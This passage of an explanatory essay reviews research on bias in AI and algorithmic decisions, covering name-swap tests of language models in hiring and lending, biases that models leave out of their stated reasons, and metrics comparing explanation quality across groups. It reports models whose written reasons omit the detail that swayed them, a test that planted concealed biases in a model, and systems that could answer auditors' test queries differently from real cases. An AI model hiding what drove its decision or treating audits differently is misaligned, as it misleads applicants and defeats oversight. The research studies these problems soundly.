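| 953 | 443 | 186 | Yes |

A single flip gives a result of exactly zero, and even five flips in the same direction are not enough.

The last row comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested fourteen language models on pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one distinctive of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, gave the two applications different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

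Gao and colleagues chose settings that make a model give the same answer every time, so every flip should have come from the change of name. An applicant who learned that the model would have accepted her under another name would have a strong complaint, whatever the model's average results. But she couldn't conclude from her own case that the model favours white applicants, because almost a third of the flips went the other way. Names also differ in length, spelling and familiarity, and any of these may affect a model's answer.

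A single flip is even harder to interpret when a model's answers vary from run to run. An auditor could separate the effect of the name from this randomness by running each version of one person's application repeatedly. She would then know whether the name mattered for that person, but she would still need to test many names to know whether race was the reason.

### Biases that models rarely mention

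Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use swap tests to look for what they call unverbalized biases. A detail in an application counts as one if it meets two conditions:

1. It influences decisions. More decisions flip in one direction than in the other, and McNemar's test finds the difference significant.
2. The model rarely gives it as a reason. Among the cases where the decision flipped, the model cites the detail in no more than 30%.

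"Bias" is a neutral term here, so the detail might turn out to be a legitimate reason that the model failed to mention.

The method doesn't need a list of suspected biases, because one language model reads 30 applications for a task and proposes details that could sway a biased human. Another writes two versions of each application, with the detail changed in opposite directions. The model being tested then decides on both versions and explains its reasoning. Testing many details increases the risk that one will appear significant by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of details. With 100 details, the threshold for each is 0.05%.

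Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models from 2025 on three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all those involving race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older prejudices, but they have no direct evidence of this.

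The table shows five pairs in which a model reached opposite decisions. The effect is the difference in approval rates across all pairs in that test, and the last column shows how often the model cited the changed detail when its decision flipped.

| Model and task | Refused version and reason | Approved version and reason | Effect (points) | Detail cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loan | Caucasian janitor: an income of $156,564 looks suspicious for the job | African American janitor: the same income is strong | 6.0 | 1.7% |
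| Gemma 3 27B, loan | Casual wording: borrowing for a holiday is a warning sign | Formal wording: strong finances outweigh the purpose | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | Christopher: an SAT score of 1130 is not competitive | Christina: the score may not reflect her ability | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, IT job | No Spanish: lacks direct IT experience | Spanish: broad experience suits the company | 4.0 | 11.8% |
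| Gemma 3 12B, loan | Grammatical errors: the credit score is too low | Flawless English: low debt and a stable job | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Most readers would find the janitor's refusal convincing, because $156,564 is a surprising income for a janitor. The refusal looks unfair only when compared with the approval, in which the model treated the same income as a strength.

### Why one flip isn't enough

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 decisions over 2,500 applications.

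In one pair, the model's explanation for refusing one version was that the applicant's debt relative to income was an insurmountable concern. Its explanation for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across the test, the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, so someone who read one of those responses at random would probably have found nothing about religion.

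The net figure also leaves out many flips that cancel each other. Working backwards from the reported p-value gives an estimate of roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The flips against it could come from randomness in the model's answers or from side effects of the rewording. If such flips are equally likely in both directions, they also account for about 130 of the 220 in favour, which leaves about 90 that religion would explain.

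So if an auditor found one flip in favour of a minority applicant, it would probably be an accident. An auditor who found a flip in the opposite direction might conclude that the model preferred the majority religion. The counts show the bias, but not which of the 220 decisions it caused.

An applicant has less evidence than either auditor because she sees only one decision on one version. If her letter cites high debt and her debt is high, she has no reason to suspect anything else. An auditor who read all 2,500 refusals and approvals without the matching versions would find a lot about debt and little about religion.

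### Influences that models do mention

These results don't mean that language models usually hide their reasons. Across the seven models and three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues examined 2,247 combinations of a model and a detail, and only 52 of them, or 2.3%, met both conditions for an unverbalized bias. For the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, they give reasons why the remaining combinations dropped out:

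- In 47% of these cases, the model already cited the detail often in its ordinary answers.
- In 36%, the model cited it too often in the cases where the decision flipped.
- In 17%, the effect was not statistically significant.

The models' explanations consistently disclosed some of the largest influences. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points in one test, and the model cited location in every case where the decision flipped. A willingness to learn added 18 points, and the model always cited it. English proficiency added 21.5 points in a hiring test, where the model cited it 79% of the time. In the loan task, English proficiency had an effect of only 2 to 5 points, and three models rarely mentioned it. An employer who reads explanations may therefore learn about the main influences on a decision but miss the smaller ones.

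These figures are limited as evidence of honesty, however. When a model often mentioned a detail in its ordinary answers, Arcuschin and colleagues dropped the detail before measuring its effect. The 47% therefore shows that models discuss many details, but not that they describe the influence of those details correctly.

Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually transparent. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One answer, for example, said that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. The other six models had 30 different unverbalized biases between them. Of the 30, Grok shared only three. It mentioned the relevant detail in ten other cases, and the effect was not significant in the remaining 17.

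But a model can mention race without admitting that it affected the decision. In the loan task, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Under the definition, dismissing a detail still counts as citing it, so a model could call race irrelevant, be influenced by it anyway and escape detection. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that Grok could still have underlying biases even though it mentions such details.

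They also tested their method on planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide this or explain it openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In the six failures, the program that checks for citations wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the detail. In a separate comparison, the program's judgments matched those of human readers 84% of the time, and it more often counted a mention that wasn't there than missed a real one. Both results suggest that the method misses some unverbalized biases.

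Training a model to reason at length did not make it disclose more of what influenced its decisions. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started from the same base model, but only QwQ had this training. In the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97% of the details that had a significant effect. In an earlier study by James Chua and Owain Evans, which used artificial hints such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, reasoning models mentioned using the hints 59% of the time and other models 7%. Such a hint is probably easier for a model to detect than the effect of a name on its decision.

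### Asking for reasons

Even if explanations can't be trusted to reveal a bias, asking a model to write one before it decides may reduce the bias, though not reliably. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version of Claude for that last test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone.

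In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, using 18 models and 100 jobs in Singapore. They wrote one résumé without a name for each job, then made 40 versions of it by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. For example, a résumé might list Mandarin and Hokkien, or volunteering at a mosque. The models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, so leaving out names did not make the applications anonymous.

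The models assessed the résumés either by comparing each version with the original or by scoring every version from 1 to 100. In half the tests, they had to write two or three sentences of reasons before answering. Tan and colleagues then measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups.

| Task | Measure | Gap without reasons | Gap with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two résumés | Share of comparisons won | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
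| Scoring one résumé at a time | Share of jobs where the group got the top score | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The average gap rose slightly in both tasks, but it fell for some models. Tan and colleagues ran four statistical tests of whether more models got worse than better, and none was significant. They write that asking for explanations "may amplify bias", which is possible, but their results are also compatible with no overall effect. The results do show that written reasons are not a reliable general remedy.

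The direction of the bias differed from that in the American results. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men usually did best, and those that suggested Indian or Malay women often did worst. Some activities, such as a robotics club, may indicate a candidate's skills. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues checked, although no job required a particular language.

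### Tests on newer models

Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, as did Arcuschin and colleagues. Gao and colleagues included models released as late as April 2026. Apart from GPT-3.5, every model in their study either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

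Names can change individual answers without producing an average gap. Every model from 2024 or later, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave different answers in at least 547 of the 24,024 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's flips went about equally in both directions. If its answers were as repeatable as Gao and colleagues intended, hundreds of applications succeeded or failed because of a name. The models answered in one word, so the study can't show whether newer models would mention names in an explanation.

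Roy and colleagues tested four newer models in November 2026: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Given a clear job description, the models showed little or no bias between groups on average. When asked to invent example candidates instead, they showed signs of gender bias and a tendency to leave out names associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have historically faced severe discrimination. Roy and colleagues warn that the lack of significant differences in the hiring test doesn't make the models neutral.

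Results for interviews may not carry over to pay either, since Keita and colleagues found higher average salary estimates for men.

### Do people notice?

An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal a bias, because the reader may not recognise a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people and a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay on time. The data came from real loans on the website Prosper, but the researchers added invented details that made the model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which could be a women's college.

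Each participant first judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so participants had little reason to be suspicious based on the numbers alone. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart showed the calculation accurately because the model simply added up weighted features.

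The charts helped people notice unfairness when they showed gender. People whose charts showed a university instead did no better than people who saw no charts. One participant accepted a low prediction for a graduate of a women's college because the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

Noticing the bias was not enough to correct it. In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates fell. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people justify the model's predictions instead of questioning them. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's.

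After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model's approval rate for women was less than 80% of its rate for men. Some also learned which universities were women's colleges. This information made people who saw the charts that included universities more likely to call the model unfair, and led them to approve more women. But it only made up for the harm the charts had done, since people who had both the charts and the information did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither.

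Information about the bias didn't persuade everyone. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

The participants were online workers, and loan officers might know more about common proxies. But the researchers chose a fairly obvious proxy. A reader can connect a women's college with gender, but few would know what a particular postcode or length of credit history reveals about an applicant.

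A reader is in an even worse position if the institution wants to conceal a bias. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) found that an institution could offer a checkable justification for about 88% of decisions by a deliberately racist system.

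## Comparing explanations across groups

Researchers already use group metrics on explanations, which challenges the claim that the metrics don't apply there. A group metric needs a property that each case either has or lacks, and an explanation can have such a property just as a decision can.

Suppose the lender explains each decision as LIME does, by fitting a simple formula to its system's outputs for inputs similar to the applicant's. An auditor can compare the formula's prediction with the system's decision. The two agree for 95 of the 100 applicants in group A and 85 of the 100 in group B. If these applicants are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the lender probably gives group B worse explanations.

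This is a group metric with the same form as statistical parity, with "explained correctly" in place of "approved". The claim is therefore false for collections of explanations, though it still holds for a single one. The declined applicant belongs to B, but she can't tell from the gap whether her explanation is among the 15 that don't match the system's decisions. She also can't safely put the chance at 15%. If 13 of the 15 went to the 52 people in B whom the lender declined, the rate among them is 25%. An auditor could check whether her explanation is correct by comparing her formula with her decision, without using any rates.

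### Fidelity gaps

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, call such differences fidelity gaps and define two versions. The first is the overall fidelity minus that of the worst-served group. The second is the average difference between pairs of groups:

maximum gap from average = F(everyone) − F(worst-served group)

mean gap between groups = average of |F(g) − F(h)| over all pairs of groups g and h

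In the example, overall fidelity is 90%, so the first gap is 5 points and the second is 10. If A had 900 applicants and B had 100, overall fidelity would be 94% and the first gap would be 9 points. A lender that reported only the 94% would overstate the fidelity of the explanations B receives.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and explained them with four methods. These were LIME, SHAP, and two methods that approximate the whole model, one with a small decision tree and the other by adding up a separate curve for each feature.

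| Dataset | Prediction | People | Groups | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 20.6 points between groups |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 21.4 points from average |
| Intensive care | Death in the unit | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 8.1 points between groups (AUROC) |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 2.4 points between groups |

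Three of these gaps come from LIME's explanations of a neural network and measure how often the explanation agrees with the model. The intensive care figure comes from a decision tree and uses AUROC, which measures how well the explanation ranks patients whom the model expects to die above the others. The largest gap in agreement on that dataset was only 2.2 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues point out that the worst-served group is not always the minority. In their results for the Adult dataset, the fidelity of LIME's explanations for the worst-served group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the other group's. With two groups, the first gap equals the second multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data, so that share was about a third. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so LIME's explanations were less faithful for men, the majority.

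A gap in fidelity can also distort what an auditor concludes about the system itself. Write f for the system's decision, g for the explanation's prediction, and e for the average of g − f within a group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

approval gap according to the explanations = true approval gap + (e_A − e_B)

The lender's true gap is 14 points. If every disagreement is a case where the formula predicts approval but the lender refused, e is 5 points in A and 15 in B, and the explanations show a gap of only 4 points. If five of B's 15 disagreements go the other way, e is 5 points in both groups, and the explanations show the full 14-point gap even though they are still wrong more often for B. The 20.6-point gap on Adult mostly resembled the second case, because the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points.

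SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, since its attributions add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when it used only some of the features, and LIME's gaps grew as its explanations got shorter. This is a concern for refusal letters, which usually give only a few reasons.

Making the model fairer did not reliably make its explanations fairer. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the law school network to bring its pass predictions closer together across races, the decision tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets.

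They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. They estimated more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. This estimate is only illustrative, because their assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from a study of a different task.

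### Other measures of quality

An explanation can agree with a system's output and still leave out what mattered. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, therefore use another measure of fidelity for complex models. They keep the explanation's most important features fixed, add a little random noise to all the others, and record how much the model's score changes. After m repetitions the result is

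prediction gap = (1/m) × Σ |score of the original − score of altered copy j|

A large value means that the explanation missed something. Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three datasets and found that explanation quality was more likely to differ between groups when the model was complex. SHAP was among the methods most prone to these differences. This is consistent with SHAP's perfect record in the other study, because attributions can add up to the right total even if the largest ones don't belong to the features the score is most sensitive to.

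In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) rank everyone's explanations by quality and look only at the top K percent. Their ratio-based metric compares the share of each group's explanations that rank in the top K percent, and their value-based metric compares the average quality of those explanations. Suppose the auditor takes the best 20% of the lender's 200 explanations, and these include 24 of group A's 100 and 16 of group B's 100. The ratio-based gap is 24% − 16% = 8 percentage points. If each group had 20 explanations in the top 20%, that gap would be zero, but A's might average 0.9 for quality and B's 0.6, a value-based gap of 0.3.

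Neither metric uses the other 160 explanations, so the lender could pass both while giving B all of the worst ones.

Zhao and colleagues' quality score creates a further problem for the declined applicant. They hide the feature that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the model's prediction is still correct. An explanation scores 1 if a correct prediction becomes wrong, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if a wrong prediction becomes correct. The lender's system wrongly predicted that the applicant would default, so her explanation can score only 0 or −1, however accurately it describes the system. The same limit applies to everyone who receives a wrong prediction, although they have the most reason to want a good explanation.

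Zhao and colleagues treat a gap in explanation quality between groups as a sign that the model is biased. The fidelity results suggest more caution, because the size of the gap depends heavily on the explanation method, even for the same model.

A comparison by race and another by sex can both miss a problem that affects, for example, only Black women. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, address this by comparing every combination of the protected attributes. They measure stability, or how little an explanation changes when the person's details change slightly:

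1. They make several altered copies of a person's file by adding noise and blanking out some features.
2. They explain each copy with a mixture of SHAP and LIME and measure its distance d from the original explanation. The person's stability score is the average of 1 / (1 + d), so an explanation that never changes scores 1.
3. They average the scores for each subgroup, separately for people with different true outcomes, and then combine the two averages.
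4. They compare the subgroups in pairs, giving weight only to pairs that include the least stable ones.

On data about reoffending, an ordinary neural network's explanations had a stability of 0.73 for one subgroup and 0.85 to 0.88 for the other three. When Popoola and Sheppard chose a model for accuracy, statistical parity and a low MESD together, all four subgroups scored between 0.89 and 0.92. But stable explanations can still be wrong. If the lender gave "short credit history" as the reason for every refusal, its explanations would be perfectly stable, even when that wasn't the real reason.

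Scores for small subgroups can be noisy, so MESD pulls them towards the average. It gives a subgroup's own data a weight of n / (n + λ), where n is the subgroup's size and λ is a number the auditor chooses. With λ = 50, a subgroup of 50 people gets half its score from its own data. Without this adjustment, the smallest subgroup in the reoffending data scored 0.65 and the others scored 0.72 to 0.75. The low score could be noise or a real problem that affects few people, and the adjustment narrows the gap in either case.

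### Same circumstances, same explanations

The survey of explanation fairness by Popoola and Sheppard proposes a condition that is meant to unite such metrics. If E is the explanation, R a person's relevant features and G the group, it requires

P(E | R = r, G = A) = P(E | R = r, G = B)

for every possible r. In other words, among people whose relevant features are the same, each kind of explanation should be equally common in both groups. Suppose the lender refuses many applicants with the same short credit history and the same high debt. If 70% of the letters to those in A put debt first, 70% of the letters to those in B should too.

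Testing the condition requires many letters, because a single letter has no distribution to compare. The result also depends on which features count as relevant, as it does for conditional statistical parity. The survey excludes proxies for the protected attribute, but many proxies, such as income, also help to predict repayment. An auditor who excludes income will find differences that the lender can explain by income, but including it may lead the auditor to excuse unfair differences.

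The survey covers more than 300 publications and describes some of them incorrectly. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) examines how to divide a model's statistical parity gap between its features, using data on income and reoffending. The survey wrongly reports that the paper found SHAP and LIME explanations to be less faithful and less stable for minority patients. The mistake matters because the survey relies on this supposed finding to argue that groups with little data get worse explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues do provide evidence of unequal explanations, but the larger group fared worse in the Adult data.

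Begley and colleagues found that comparing attributions for one feature can mislead. When they retrained an income model so that it no longer used sex, the attribution for sex fell to zero. But the gap in predictions between men and women only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, because the model now relied more on marital status and family relationship. Only the total across all features showed the remaining gap. They use average attributions rather than those for single cases, which "only explain individual predictions".

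The survey also gives formulas for the metrics of Zhao and colleagues that differ from the originals. These formulas use a fixed quality threshold and averages over whole groups, and would include the 160 explanations that the original metrics leave out. The survey also says that Waller and colleagues trace "causal chains" from features to disparities, but their method contains no causal model and starts from one person's result.

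### Tests for one explanation

In *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) ask why a system treated one person differently from similar people. In their example, a model predicts a low income for a Black local government employee with a bachelor's degree, but a high income for the five people most similar to her. Two of the five have a different type of employer, three have a different education and all five are white. Each person counts as evidence that the characteristics they don't share with her explain the different prediction, so race comes out as the main reason. One of the five differs from her only in race, at least on the three features in the example, so comparing the two amounts to a ready-made swap test.

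This method needs other people's files and the system's predictions for them, but not group rates, true outcomes or a list of protected attributes. Other tests can start with only the declined applicant's file.

| Test | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Promised change | Would the change in the explanation have altered the decision? | A way to run an altered file |
| Fit nearby | Does the explanation match the system for slightly different files? | Many runs, with scores as well as decisions |
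| Swap | Does changing only the group, or a sign of it, alter the decision or the reasons? | Altered runs with an explanation for each, and repeats if answers vary |
| Similar people | What separates her from similar applicants whom the lender approved? | Other applicants' files and decisions |

To check the promised change, the auditor enters the $57,000 income from the counterfactual explanation. The system approves the loan, which shows that the promise is true. She should also try $56,000, which gives a score of 0.696 and a refusal, showing that the lender didn't ask for much more than necessary. Neither run shows that $57,000 will be enough next year, because the lender may have retrained its system by then.

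The auditor can use the measure from Dai and colleagues to test how well the explanation fits the model near this case. She keeps the applicant's credit history and debt fixed and varies everything else slightly. If the score moves by 0.01 on average, the two reasons in the letter cover most of what matters near this case. If it moves by 0.10, the letter left out something important. She still has to decide how much she can vary the other inputs before the change no longer counts as slight.

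A swap test can reveal different reasons even when the decision stays the same. Suppose the applicant's attributions are −0.10 for credit history and −0.07 for debt, and changing only her group swaps the two numbers. Her score is still 0.66, but the attributions have changed by a total of 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard describes a metric called EDiff that averages such changes over many people. Each change, before averaging, tests one explanation. With language models, the auditor compares the written reasons instead, as in the résumé tests where the same career counted for one candidate and against another.

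All of these tests rely on the lender's system treating an auditor's queries like real applications. According to the survey, it might not. A lender could build software that recognises test queries and answers them with a fair model, while using an unfair one for real customers. If the software recognised every test query, no number of queries would expose the difference. The auditor would need to inspect the deployed system or compare her results with records of real decisions.

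The applicant can run almost none of these tests herself, so in practice they depend on the lender's own staff, or on a regulator or court that can demand access.

### Showing a model's bias beside its advice

Even if group figures can't be used to judge a single recommendation, they might help the person who has to act on it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They recruited 48 people in the United States, none of them chosen for expertise, to decide whether to grant parole. The candidates came from the Florida court records behind the COMPAS debate, but the researchers assigned copies of each criminal history equally to Black and white men and women. Half of the candidates had reoffended.

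Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they decided alone. In another, they saw an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole. In the third, a chart beside the recommendation showed how biased the model was against Black or white people, and how much each feature contributed to that bias.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
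| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Reoffenders among those denied parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by candidate's race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by candidate's sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| *Gap that chance alone would produce (points)* | *27* | *19* | *14* |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

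Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. Seven of the ten gaps they measured differed significantly between conditions. Overall accuracy did not change, and participants found the version with charts harder to use.

The row in italics, which is not from the study, gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. The researchers calculated each participant's gap as an absolute difference, so a gap in either direction counts as bias. A participant who decides alone sees four Black and four white candidates. Even if she judges both groups equally well, she may by chance get three right in one group and two in the other, a 25-point gap. Chance gaps tend to be smaller with 16 candidates in each group. A person who is right 60% of the time for both groups would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, at least as large as the gaps in the study.

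The study's results are therefore what one would expect if the charts had no effect on fairness. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but the calculation suggests they did. The charts showed only racial bias, yet the gap by sex fell just as much. Daish and colleagues say they can't explain why the charts worked, but the different numbers of decisions would account for the apparent effect.

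The apparent improvement in decisions to deny parole is doubtful too. Because half the candidates reoffended, anyone who is right more than half the time must be right in more than half of their denials. Participants were right 60.2% of the time overall, so it is odd that they were right in only 45.3% of their denials on average. One possible reason is that some participants denied parole to few or no candidates, which makes this percentage erratic or undefined.

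Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to real parole decisions. The bias figures came from a random number generator and the recommendations were right only half the time, so participants had nothing to gain from using either. Many also misread the charts. On average, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Parole officers might read the charts better. But if an accurate chart showed that the model's advice to deny parole was wrong more often for Black candidates, an officer could trust that advice less for all of them and still not know whether it was wrong about a particular candidate.
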